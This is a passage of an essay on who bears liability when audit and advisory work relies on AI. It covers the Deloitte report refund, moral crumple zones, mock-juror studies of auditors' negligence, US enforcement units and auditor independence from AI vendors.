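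Deloitte's partial refund to the Australian government in 2025 shows how limited a contractual remedy can be. A government department had paid about A$440,000 for a review of the computer system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, found false references and an invented quotation from a court judgment in the report. Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used a language model, and repaid the final instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations hadn't changed.

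Auditing standards didn't apply to this advisory work, so the dispute was mainly between Deloitte and its client. A refund may be adequate when the main damage is to a list of references, but it would do little for the medical equipment company, which might get back a £1 million audit fee after losing £20 million. Rudge could look up the references because the report was public, whereas outsiders can't see an audit file.

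### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the blame often falls on the nearest human, even if that person had little control over the system. She compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

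One of her examples is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to take over when flying was hardest, and they had little practice in flying manually at high altitude because the autopilot usually did it. Yet much of the attention afterwards went to the pilots' mistakes.

*JOLT Digest*, an online publication of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, applies the idea to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver was streaming a television show, which *JOLT Digest* treats as a typical lapse by someone whose only task is to watch a machine that nearly always works. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide.

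The junior reviewer in the medical equipment audit is in a similar position. If the afternoon lasted four hours, the reviewer had an average of 48 seconds for each of the 300 approvals. The reviewer didn't set that pace and didn't know about the model update. But the audit file has the reviewer's name beside all 30 contracts, while the record of the inadequate test is in the firm's central files.

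The partner fits Elish's description less well, since a partner can order more tests, delay the opinion or refuse to sign it, and is well paid for carrying the responsibility. But the partner may have little control over the tool if the firm makes every team use it.

Supporters of the present rules can reply that the firm has its own duties. ISQM 1 makes the firm responsible for its technology, so a regulator can punish it for the weak certification test and the unrealistic pace of review. Jones and Highley expect investigations to extend beyond the audit team to the firm's quality management systems. *Board Agenda* reports that the FRC decided in March 2026 to do fewer formal inspections and rely more on those systems, so the FRC has more reason to check whether they work.

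Firm-level duties are a good answer for the junior reviewer if investigators look at the central files and not just the name on the approval. They are a less complete answer for the partner, because nobody else shares the penalty of being excluded from the profession. They also leave out the vendor, so if the update was the main cause, the heaviest penalties may still fall on people who couldn't have prevented the failure.

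### How jurors judge auditors who used AI

In the United States, a jury may decide whether an auditor was negligent. To study how jurors might decide, researchers have described a failed audit to people who could serve on a jury, varying how the auditor did the work. In several of these experiments, participants judged the auditor more harshly for using AI.

Data analysis often flags more exceptions than auditors can follow up. In *Audit Data Analytics and Jurors' Assessment of Auditor Negligence* (Olvera, Kipp and colleagues, 2020), jurors judged auditors more negligent when AI chose the sample of exceptions to investigate than when members of the audit team chose it. They saw the failure as more foreseeable and thought the auditors had done more to cause it. They were harshest when AI made the choice and no professional standard covered this kind of analysis, so clear standards might protect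 auditors as well as investors.

*The Effects of the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Task Complexity* describes another experiment, which compared AI and human auditors on simple and complex procedures. Jurors were more likely to find negligence when AI had performed the procedure, especially a complex one, because they considered the use of AI less trustworthy.

*When Does Reliance on Technology Elevate Auditor Liability?* reports two experiments in which relying on technology increased the auditor's liability only when the task required subjective judgement and the missed misstatement was a fraud by management. Both conditions could apply to the medical equipment company's auditor. Matching sales to delivery notes is fairly objective, but deciding whether £12 million of returnable goods counted as sales takes judgement, and the finance director was committing fraud.

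AI can also help an auditor's defence, since jurors who distrust its judgement may still consider it unbiased towards the client. Libby and Witz (2024), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the effect of independence conflicts*, varied whether a human or AI performed the audit procedures and whether the firm had been careful to look independent of its client. In both experiments, failing to look independent did less damage when AI had done the work, because jurors still saw the auditor as objective.

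Auditors who overrule a tool take a different risk. An older experiment with actual jurors tested decision aids, software that recommends a judgement to the auditor. When the aid was highly reliable, jurors held an auditor who overrode it more responsible for the failure than one who had used no aid. They assigned less blame to an auditor who followed it. Given the newer experiments as well, using AI may count against auditors, and so may rejecting its advice.

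A regulator's permission to use an audit method may not protect auditors much in a jury trial. *Does Susceptibility to the Numerosity Heuristic Impact Juror Assessments of Auditors' Liability?* (2021) found that guidance allowing external auditors to rely on a client's internal auditors could increase the external auditors' litigation risk. Reliance on a certified AI tool might have the same effect, although the experiment didn't involve AI.

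The order of the work may matter too. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that the way a radiologist used AI affected how mock jurors in a malpractice case saw the radiologist's liability. In one arrangement, called a double read, the radiologist examines the scan before and after seeing the AI system's result. The case closest to the missed schedules is one in which the AI system itself misses the abnormality, and it isn't known whether a double read reduces liability then (AJMC, 2026).

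Jurors in these experiments read a short summary, while a real jury hears both sides for days. Much of the audit research predates ChatGPT, and people who now use AI every day may judge it differently. In England a judge would normally decide the case alone. Many American claims settle before trial, but lawyers negotiate the amount partly by predicting what a jury would do, so jurors' attitudes still affect what audit firms pay.

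### Enforcement in the United States

On 10 November 2026, the PCAOB divided its enforcement staff into five specialised units (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026). One of these, the Super Intelligence Unit, will assess emerging risks from AI in public company audits and support its appropriate use, according to *PCAOB targets audit risks with five new specialist enforcement units* (Umesh, 2026). Combining these roles is unusual for an enforcement team, since firms may be less open with advisers whose colleagues could investigate them.

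The other units cover the largest firms, smaller firms, firms outside the United States, and audit failures linked to signs of fraud. If the medical equipment company were also listed in New York and a Big Four firm's British practice had audited it, the case would fit every unit except the one for smaller firms. The PCAOB will also work closely with the Financial Reporting and Accounting Unit, which the SEC set up in August to pursue accounting fraud and misconduct by auditors (Ho, 2026, *SEC forms specialized unit to tackle accounting fraud*).

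The new structure doesn't necessarily mean more cases. The SEC has cut the budget of the PCAOB's enforcement unit by 15%, according to Accounting Today's *SEC targets auditing 'bad actors' with new enforcement team*. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity* shows that in 2025 the PCAOB completed 28 auditing cases before its chair, Erica Williams, left in July, and only five under her acting successor. More than 98% of that year's penalties in auditing cases came during Williams's tenure.

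The SEC is also bringing fewer cases, but it emphasises individuals. It filed 348 enforcement actions in its 2026 financial year, down from 456, and two-thirds of its standalone actions charged at least one person. Its targets included an engagement partner and an audit firm, according to Legal 500's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results For Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). This focus may deter careless partners, but it also makes Elish's warning more relevant, because the person who signed the opinion is easier to identify than the person who approved an inadequate software test.

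### When the auditor depends on a company it audits

An audit firm may buy AI tools from a company it also audits. US rules prohibit an audit firm from having a direct business relationship with a company it audits, but allow it to buy the company's products as an ordinary customer. Under the IESBA code, purchases on normal commercial terms are also generally acceptable, but a large or unusual purchase may threaten the auditor's independence.

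In 2004 an SEC administrative judge banned EY's US firm from accepting new listed audit clients for six months because of its business dealings with PeopleSoft, a software company it audited. EY paid PeopleSoft royalties on a product that used PeopleSoft's code, and earned fees by installing PeopleSoft's systems for other companies. An audit firm that develops and markets AI agents jointly with a vendor would have a similar problem if it audited that vendor, but a firm that only pays for access to the vendor's model probably wouldn't.

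The exception for ordinary customers works best when the customer can easily go elsewhere. A firm that has built its whole audit platform on one model may need a year to move to another and recertify every tool. If its auditors questioned £500 million of the vendor's revenue, the partners would feel pressure even without a threat, because they would know that the vendor could raise its prices or decline to renew the contract.

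Such ties also limit a vendor's choice of auditor, because there are only four large networks. EY can build its agents on Microsoft's cloud without this conflict because Deloitte audits Microsoft. If Microsoft wanted to appoint EY instead, EY might first have to give up any joint work. A vendor with close partnerships with three of the four networks would have only one left.

Confidentiality creates a further difficulty. Suppose the team auditing the vendor learns from internal reports that the latest version of the model reads scanned documents badly. Auditors must not use one client's confidential information to benefit another, so the team couldn't simply warn colleagues who were about to run the same model on the medical equipment company's contracts.
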